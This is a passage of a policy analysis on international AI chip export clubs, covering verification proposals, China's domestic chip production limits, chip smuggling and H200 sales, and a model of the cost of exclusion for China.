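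A club may do better to leave some states out. In a model by Bourany (2024), the best available climate club excludes Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, even with a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. Bringing in these fossil fuel producers would require lowering the carbon tax for all the other members, which would not be worth it.

These climate models are more useful for understanding how clubs work than for predicting how many states would join a chip club, because their penalties cover nearly all trade, while a chip club would withhold only one kind of good. A complete ban on that good may still hurt a state more than a 2% tariff on everything, especially if the state cannot make the good itself.

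### Needing buyers and needing suppliers

A diamond exporter can do little to replace foreign buyers, because few people at home want rough diamonds. If it is shut out of a market, it loses sales as soon as it tries to sell its next parcel.

Very few states have companies that can supply advanced AI chips, and those states could cut off most of an outsider's legal imports without persuading anyone else to join. Further members would be useful mainly because each could block a route for diverting chips or stop outsiders from renting compute on its territory. A country with no chip industry but many data centres could therefore be an important member.

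The buyer also has more time to adjust. Its existing chips keep working, so exclusion at first only slows the growth of its compute. Meanwhile, it can try to make its own chips. A diamond exporter without a cutting industry would find it much harder to replace its foreign buyers.

Enforcing the ban also costs members more in the chip trade than in the diamond trade. Diamond buyers could replace the Republic of Congo's stones, but a chip company that turns away a large customer loses the sale unless another customer wants the chips. There probably is another customer when memory and packaging are as scarce as they were in 2025. If supply exceeded demand, the members' own companies would press their governments to relax the ban.

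An outsider that makes chips needs foreign suppliers until its own factories can replace them. It also needs buyers for what those factories produce, because a chip factory is so expensive that its owner has to spread the cost over a great many chips. A small producer could not sell enough at home and would be almost as exposed to exclusion as a diamond exporter. A producer with a large home market might manage without foreign customers, and it could also sell to any other state that stayed out of the club.

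## Proposed chip clubs and the place they give China

China is the producer most likely to manage outside a chip club. Of the main proposals, one makes China a founder, one expects it to stay outside, and one leaves the question open, but they rely on similar checks. Inspectors would register AI chips, track them to their buyers and monitor their use, and the club would then decide which states could buy more.

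### From the factory to the certificate

Under a chip register, the maker would give each AI chip a unique number and record it at the factory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a register could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Chinese, so the register would miss any chips that Chinese companies design and make in China, and inspectors could not use it to count the world's AI chips.

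Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a system in which inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Any factory where this is impossible must stop production. They expect the system to work today because so few companies supply the essential parts and machines. Member governments could close factories on their own territory, but no member could close one in China. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that a secret factory could not currently make frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex to hide. That difficulty would matter little if China were outside the club, because its factories could operate openly.

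Once the chips leave the factory, the club must make sure they reach Brazil and stay there. Belfield proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If chips disappear, the last recorded holder is answerable for them, so every company has a reason to be careful about its customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require two weeks' notice of each transfer, approval from a central technical body and a chance for inspectors to watch. With China outside the club, these rules would still cover the club's own chips. But if the club turned down the Brazilian company, it could order from a Chinese maker, and the club's records would not show the sale.

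At the data centre, inspectors compare the chips with the register and check what the chips are doing, for example by measuring power use and network traffic. In Koopmanschap and Barten's system, operators switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors also have to find undeclared data centres. If the club tracked all new chips, inspectors would need to search only once, when the agreement began, because hidden sites could get no more chips afterwards. If a producer outside the club could supply those sites, inspectors would have to keep searching.

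That search gets much harder as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. Inspectors cannot rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 if its owner is trying to hide it. These limits are uncertain because the 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

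After checking the chips, the club has to assess the state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify governments rather than companies. The body would check that a government had passed the agreed rules and could enforce them. The Kimberley Process checked only the rules when it admitted the Republic of Congo. A state that used both Chinese chips and the club's would be hard to certify, because inspectors would have no delivery records for the Chinese chips and couldn't tell whether they had been shown all of them.

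Finally, members refuse to supply states without a certificate. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments by default refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the monitored system. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Three include export controls on AI chips, and two include controls on the equipment for making them. Only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing, although two others would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. A state that could not import chips might therefore still be able to rent them through the cloud.

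An outsider would become more of a concern even if its chip supply never grew. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years.

### What each club would demand and withhold

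Three of the proposals are detailed enough to compare.

| Proposal | What a state must do | What outsiders lose | Who decides | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Adopt and enforce common rules for civilian AI | Buyers for their AI products and, optionally, supplies of chips | An international body certifies states, and members impose the bans by national law | Open |
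| Belfield | Meet the safeguards of an international AI agency | Large quantities of the newest AI chips | The agency monitors compliance, and exporting states refuse sales | Probably outside |
| Scher and colleagues | Accept limits on AI training and research, with inspections | AI chips and the equipment for making them | A council that begins with the United States and China | Founder |

Trager and colleagues propose a certifying body called the International AI Organization. Their first penalty is an import ban, under which members would refuse AI products unless every state in the supply chain had a certificate. Making its own chips would not protect an uncertified China from this ban, because a Chinese company that trained a model entirely on Chinese hardware still could not sell it, or a product that relied on it, in member countries.

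The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can read the certificate on a parcel of diamonds but cannot see whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design an engine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on only the models would leave many Chinese exports untouched, while a ban on everything that AI had helped to make would force members to give up much of their trade with China.

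There are precedents in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety, but national authorities impose the penalties. The United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China already applies a rule of this kind, accepting foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the organisation's standards.

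Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the Chinese government would also have to concede less than if foreigners inspected its data centres. Each state would regulate its own companies, partly to protect their secrets, and military AI would be exempt. The International AI Organization might reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, presumably including China. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the same for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

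But a certificate might not get China any chips. Trager and colleagues expect that countries would need certification to import them, but that it probably wouldn't be enough, since governments already restrict these exports for other reasons. China could accept the rules, keep its foreign customers for AI products and still be unable to buy from Nvidia. Membership would then not increase its supply of foreign chips, and the import ban would be its only reason to join.

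Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would withhold only hardware. It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that meet IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's plan, a state could import large numbers of the newest AI chips only if it met the safeguards of a similar agency for AI. He expects exclusion to keep harming excluded states, because new chips soon make older ones uncompetitive and a state cannot stockpile for long. This argument is persuasive for a state with no other supplier, but for China it depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve. In 2024 Belfield thought an independent supply chain was years if not decades away.

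Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of hostility between the two governments, Chinese objections to US chip controls and fear of espionage. He also argues that the agreement is less antagonistic than those controls, because it offers a way to regain access to chips by giving verifiable assurances. China could use that route only if the agency were willing to admit it or to certify a non-member. In the final phase of his plan, members withhold chips from any state that does not participate in the agency, so China could meet every safeguard and still be denied chips if it were not invited to join.

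Another of Belfield's proposals would make the offer less attractive. He suggests that the United States and its allies conduct their largest training runs in a joint project, which might eventually get the newest chips first, or even be the only buyer. He thinks they probably wouldn't let an adversary join, again because of espionage. So even if China qualified to import chips, it might be able to buy only the previous generation.

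Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* offers states access and shared benefits in return for regulating AI. Trager and colleagues likewise want members to share safe AI technology. Shared benefits make membership more valuable without harsher penalties. They would probably appeal more to a country with little AI of its own than to China, which already has advanced AI companies.

### When members must impose the bans

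In the basic version of the plan by Trager and colleagues, each state chooses whether to pass the trade bans, so a government may hope that others will enforce them while its own companies keep their customers. The stronger version makes the bans a condition of certification after a preparation period.

Suppose that Brazil has a certificate but keeps selling chips to an uncertified state. It would lose its certificate, and the other members would have to stop selling chips to Brazil or lose theirs too. Governments normally have to act together to punish a state that breaks an agreement, but in the stronger version, enforcement would continue unless they acted together to change the rules.

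Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in maritime regulation, but they expect such a club to be harder to start, and it could also collapse more suddenly. If a very large market left, every remaining member would have to stop its AI trade with that market or give up its own certificate. Some might choose to leave too, and the rest would then lose even more trade by staying. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that reduced the club to its basic version or ended it.

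A large state that never joined would put similar pressure on the club from the start. If China were outside, any government whose companies sold AI products or chips there would have to give up those sales to get a certificate. It might agree if most of its AI trade was with members. Otherwise, it would do better to stay out too, much as the small countries did in the example with one large outsider.

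### If a major power refuses

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. Their agreement therefore demands much more of its members than the other proposals do.

The draft limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Trager and colleagues give the same number as an example of a threshold at which a developer might need a licence. Under the draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Every group of chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000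 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

Members may sell AI chips to one another, and the technical body is expected to approve these sales unless there is a reason not to. Non-members may not buy chips. The draft also allows only members to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a non-member that made all its own chips would still be in conflict with the agreement.

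It is hard to see how members could impose this on China or the United States. Scher and colleagues regard both as essential to any agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They also warn that the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait.

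If a state outside the agreement worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which could include sabotage or military force. Each member also promises to assist reasonable measures against such a state, or at least not to impede them. Export controls alone might stop a country with no chip industry, but against China or the United States, members would probably have to go beyond outcasting and threaten a nuclear-armed state.

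Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules in stages.

### Founding the club without China or with it

A club that began without China would be easier to set up. Trager and colleagues note that aligned states can agree faster and share sensitive information more readily, though other states may regard their rules as less legitimate. They also suggest that the option of starting with a small group could help bring about a wider agreement. If China expected the others to go ahead anyway, it might prefer to negotiate while it could still influence the rules. The threat of being left out would have less effect if the Chinese government thought its own factories could soon supply most of the chips it needed.

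If China were a founder, the club could register chips made in China as well as those made elsewhere. A state that lost its certificate could not buy from a Chinese seller instead, and a small importer like the one in the earlier model would be better off joining. The United States and China together could put great pressure on almost any other state.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as an equal member. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already allows nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. It could accept chip inspections in the same way.

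The founders would have much less power over each other. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which may later admit others. The council can initiate action only by consensus, and its powers include approving challenge inspections, which members request when they suspect a breach. As Article III is worded, either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Russia used a similar rule to keep its conduct off the Kimberley Process agenda.

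The draft partly makes up for this by letting each founder gather its own evidence. American and Chinese inspectors would attend the larger training runs, and both governments could keep using satellites and other intelligence. Either might well discover a breach without the council's help. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check that each was enforcing the rules at home and what should happen after a violation.

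One possible penalty is to stop the offender's chip imports. The technical body has to approve every transfer, and either founder can veto its decisions. So the United States could apparently block sales to China, and China could try to block shipments from Taiwan to the United States. But China could fall back on its own chips, and the American government could urge Taiwan to ignore China's veto.

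The rules on chipmaking equipment could make such a penalty more effective. Any transfer needs the council's consensus, and the council has to consider the risk that the receiving state will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The United States could use this rule to block China's imports of advanced machines, which would keep China dependent on foreign chips and give it more to lose by breaking the rules. But the rule binds both founders and covers domestic sales, so China would need American consent to equip its factories with Chinese machines, and the United States would need Chinese consent for ASML to supply factories in Arizona or Taiwan. Both governments might be unwilling to join on these terms.

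A founder could also respond to a breach by resuming its own AI development. This threat would not depend on who made the chips, and it might deter a government that feared losing a race. But if the founder carried it out, the agreement would have failed at its main purpose. Scher and colleagues also expect chips gathered in known facilities to be easier to disable, and they regard that prospect as a deterrent. Between the two founders, disabling chips would mean one nuclear power attacking or sabotaging the other's data centres.

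All these responses would have to come quickly. The draft lets members keep their existing chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave little time to stop a state that broke the agreement. The violator could begin a banned training run with the chips it already had, and a ban on further sales would not stop that run. If members had instead dismantled their chips and factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

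## How far China can do without the club's chips

A ban on chip sales would leave China with what its own companies can make, smuggle or rent. Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to a median estimate by Epoch AI. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million.

Chip counts make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because Huawei's chips are much weaker. The Ascend 950, its main new chip of 2026, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. Nvidia is now moving to its next generation, Rubin, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' chips to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

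Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, put the 2026 figure at 4% even if Huawei made two million chips. McGuire was arguing for strict US export controls, but his result is close to Epoch AI's. Both estimates use performance figures from the companies' own roadmaps, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because their software is less mature.

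Cambricon, the most prominent of the other Chinese chip companies, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*), but it needs the same factories as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of Chinese companies' compute, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the whole country in 2026.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 10%. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives a share of about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in electrical power, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The forecast's figures come from a database of chip owners that leaves out smuggled chips (Epoch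 AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

### Where Chinese production gets stuck

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the logic for the Ascend 950. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC also has a poor yield, meaning that many of the chips it makes don't work. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large piece of silicon is more likely to contain one than a small piece. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of pieces measuring 800 would. By the same arithmetic, about 18% would work at the size used in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C (roughly 665 square millimetres), and 35% at the size used in the 950 (roughly 400). Huawei probably accepted a weaker chip so that it could make more.

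Factory capacity is growing quickly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of logic dies a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to reach half a million wafers a month by 2030. Logic quality will improve more slowly. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, probably in time for the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

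Lithography explains the slow progress. Without ASML's EUV machines, SMIC has to use older ones and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass adds time, costs money and can introduce errors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade and doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be available before 2030. Export controls already keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so a club could hardly use withholding them as a new threat. It could offer to sell them, but none of the main proposals does.

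Memory is the tightest bottleneck. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply it. These chips are for the first stage of answering a question, when a model reads the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but moves less data in and out of memory. Another 510,000 or so depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied. That leaves 240,000 with Chinese HBM.

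Chinese companies bought some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own brand without a named manufacturer. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

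After that, memory should matter less. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then fall from 73 times to 11 times, and that Huawei's weaker logic would become the larger problem. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with faster memory than the B300, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news report. Huawei may therefore move faster than the roadmap McGuire used, which had the chip arriving in the fourth quarter of that year. But an early launch would be little evidence of how many Huawei can make.

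China is strongest in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent work to Chinese packaging firms such as JCET for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds layers of silicon directly to one another. Huawei's plan to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970 depends on these skills. The new SMIC process contributes so little that most of the gain has to come from putting more or larger pieces of logic in each package. Nobody outside the industry knows whether Chinese firms can do this without ruining too many expensive packages.

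Huawei wants to start stacking logic in layers in 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and hopes this will give it the transistor density of a much more advanced process by 2031. But Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, using better layers. Current export controls don't cover most of the foreign machines that Huawei's suppliers need for stacking. The Dutch company Besi, which sells one of the main types, made 45% of its sales in China by the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year. A chip club could add such machines to its ban. If stacking works as well as Huawei hopes, this would hurt the company more than a ban on finished chips.

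The last bottleneck is software. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, which they have refined with Nvidia over many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them.

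Software could nevertheless improve faster than hardware, because no export control stops Chinese engineers from writing it. Huawei also doesn't have to make CANN work well for every program. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* points out that a company like DeepSeek can tell Huawei which calculations its models use most, and the engineers can tune those. DeepSeek worked with Huawei in this way before releasing its V4 model in April 2026. A club that refused to sell Nvidia chips to China would give many more developers a reason to work with Huawei in this way.

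### Making do with weaker chips

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips by fast connections, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. Huawei's system of 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest system, data travelling between distant chips has to share connections with other traffic. That system therefore works best if programmers can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Some models suit this arrangement, particularly those made up of many small specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given word.

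This approach can make a big training run possible on weak chips, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. McGuire calculated that, even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 of the largest systems by 2027. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks in the same period.

Weaker chips also need more electricity for the same amount of compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is roughly twice as much power per unit of compute as in Koopmanschap and Barten's example of a 10-megawatt site. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site will use twice as much power for only 74% more compute. China can probably supply this much power, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where it equals or surpasses the United States. But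 it also needs enough chips to use that power, and Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

More efficient models need fewer chips. If a developer stores each number in a model in 8 bits instead of 16, the chip moves half as much data from memory. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek's V4, when working with very long texts, needs about 27% as much calculation for each new piece of text as the company's previous model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such gains that a policy of denying hardware rests on an outdated view of AI. But McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025.

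Both can be right, depending on the Chinese government's aims. As AI methods become more efficient, any fixed level of ability takes fewer chips, so a government that wants a good translation service or a capable military planning tool needs the club less and less. But American companies can use the same methods on far more chips, so these improvements do little to help a government that wants to overtake them.

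### Smuggled and rented compute

Smugglers have supplied a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered the country in breach of US controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Adding that 3% to the 5% estimate that excludes smuggled chips gives China about 8% of the world's compute, so smuggling could explain much of the disagreement over China's share.

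The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade, and checked the result against a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Trade figures also point to large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

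The median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is a lot compared with Huawei's output, but far too little to close the gap with the United States. Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not close it either. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

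Rented compute is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude it. US controls generally let Chinese companies use chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly asked data centre partners worldwide to earn at least 51% of their cloud revenue from customers outside China (Sen, *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*). Nvidia would have little reason to ask this unless Chinese customers already made up a large share of some partners' business. A club that also banned renting could therefore reduce China's outside supply by a significant but unknown amount, and much faster than it could slow down a chip factory.

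### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Events in 2026 showed that China might not buy all the chips other countries were willing to sell. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee. The H200 was about six times as powerful as the H20, a downgraded chip Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules. Chinese technology companies ordered more than two million H200s, although Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

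Chinese officials were less keen. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that they held emergency meetings about whether to let the chips in and considered making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips before the Lunar New Year.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chip sales to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Financial Express lists the conditions. The number of chips sold to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the sales could not reduce the US supply. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

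By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

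Beijing then began to allow a few of the chips in. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could import limited numbers for training but should use Chinese chips to run their finished models. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that US licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

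In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter mainland China, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The H200 does roughly as much arithmetic as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei would make that year. Meanwhile, unofficial sellers on the mainland were asking more than six million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

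On 17 November Nvidia reported that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the same day that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. At ServerNews's price of about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Kessler had said in July that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so most of the stockpile would have had to arrive after that. Nvidia may still have owned many of the chips, or they may have arrived after the quarter ended. The figure from the two anonymous sources may also be too high. Even if the true number was much smaller, the Chinese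 government was turning away chips that its own companies wanted.

When Beijing blocked the H20, McGuire thought it was almost certainly bargaining for a better chip. It was then offered a much better one and still limited imports, perhaps because it was hoping for Nvidia's newest chips. But limiting imports also guaranteed customers for Huawei and protected Chinese companies from depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Nvidia's halt in November made the worry about dependence look reasonable, whoever was responsible for it.

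The club can threaten to deprive China only of chips that its government would otherwise let in. High prices on the mainland show that Chinese companies would lose a great deal, but the club would be negotiating with their government, which has already chosen to accept part of that loss. The government might let in more chips if the club could guarantee supply for ten years, which an American licence did not do.

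### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about six months. The gap in chips is much larger, with Epoch AI estimating that Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

Denying chips to China could set it back by more than six months, because Chinese developers have never had to rely on Chinese chips alone. They have also trained on chips bought legally before or between rounds of controls, on smuggled chips and on rented ones. It is hard to tell how much each source contributed to a model such as DeepSeek's V4. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei did not say in its statement which one used its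 chips. The first stage needs far more compute than the later ones.

A comparison of the best models also leaves out how many people can use them. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and poorer customers may explain part of that, but a company short of chips can also train an excellent model and be unable to serve everyone who wants it. Chip denial cannot explain the whole six-month gap, because talent, data and money also affect model quality.

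### The cost of exclusion in 2026 and 2030

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much China would lose from exclusion. In the earlier model, the value of a state's compute is ten times the square root of that compute as a percentage of a member's supply, and a state joins if it would lose more than 30 from exclusion. The calculation below counts only the chips added in one year.

Before export controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If it could buy 20% of Nvidia's output as a member, it would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 on top of the 1.1 million that its own companies make. Outside the club, it would have those 1.1 million and perhaps half a million smuggled ones, about as many as were smuggled in 2025. That is 28% of its supply as a member, and it would be worth 53 if the full supply is worth 100. China would therefore lose 47 by staying out, so it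 would join. Renting compute would reduce that loss, but the estimates include no figure for it.

In a fast build-up, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. In a slow one, it could make one million in 2028, as Epoch AI expects if it uses only Chinese HBM, and two million in 2030. If Huawei accounts for 65% of Chinese output, China makes about 23 million in 2030 in the fast case and 3 million in the slow one. Smuggling again adds half a million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028. The table shows the results if Nvidia's output stays at that level and if it quadruples again by 2030, roughly repeating its expected growth from 2026 to 2028.

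The last column shows the cost if Beijing lets in only one foreign H100-equivalent for every Chinese one. This ratio is invented, but Chinese officials considered a rule of this kind for the H200.

| Case | Supply as a member (millions of H100-equivalents) | Outside supply (millions) | Cost of exclusion if China buys all it can | Cost if Beijing limits imports one for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 47 | 15 |
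| 2030, slow build-up, Nvidia grows | 83 | 3.5 | 79 | 24 |
| 2030, slow build-up, Nvidia stalls | 23 | 3.5 | 61 | 24 |
| 2030, fast build-up, Nvidia grows | 103 | 23.5 | 52 | 29 |
| 2030, fast build-up, Nvidia stalls | 43 | 23.5 | 26 | 26 |

If China buys all the chips it can, it loses more than 30 from exclusion in every case except the one where its own industry does very well and Nvidia stops growing. Exclusion could hurt China more in 2030 than in 2026 even if its own industry grows fast, because the club's output might grow just as quickly.

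With the import limit, the cost of exclusion stays below 30, and China always stays out. In the slow case with a growing Nvidia, the limit cuts the cost from 79 to 24, while a fast build-up alone cuts it only to 52. The most important uncertain number in the calculation is therefore how many foreign chips Beijing would let in, and better estimates of SMIC's yields or CXMT's output would not settle it.

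The import limit would matter less if each additional chip were worth as much as the one before. China would then lose 42 to 49 from exclusion in 2030, even with the one-for-one limit. If Nvidia stalls and the build-up is fast, it would lose 45 with or without the limit. At a cost of complying of 30, China would therefore join in every 2030 case. But that cost is also an assumption, and the Chinese government could easily put it at 50 or more.

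## What US chip controls show about running a club

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, and the other main suppliers have largely cooperated. These controls are the nearest thing to a working chip club, but they differ from a club because one government writes the rules and can change them alone. Companies elsewhere comply largely because they depend on American technology, and China could not regain normal access by accepting inspections.

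The controls are therefore good evidence on practical matters, such as how to stop an outsider from renting chips and how it might retaliate. They are weaker evidence on whether independent governments would agree to run such a market together.

### From the first controls to a list of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They required exporters to get a licence to send China high-performance chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022).

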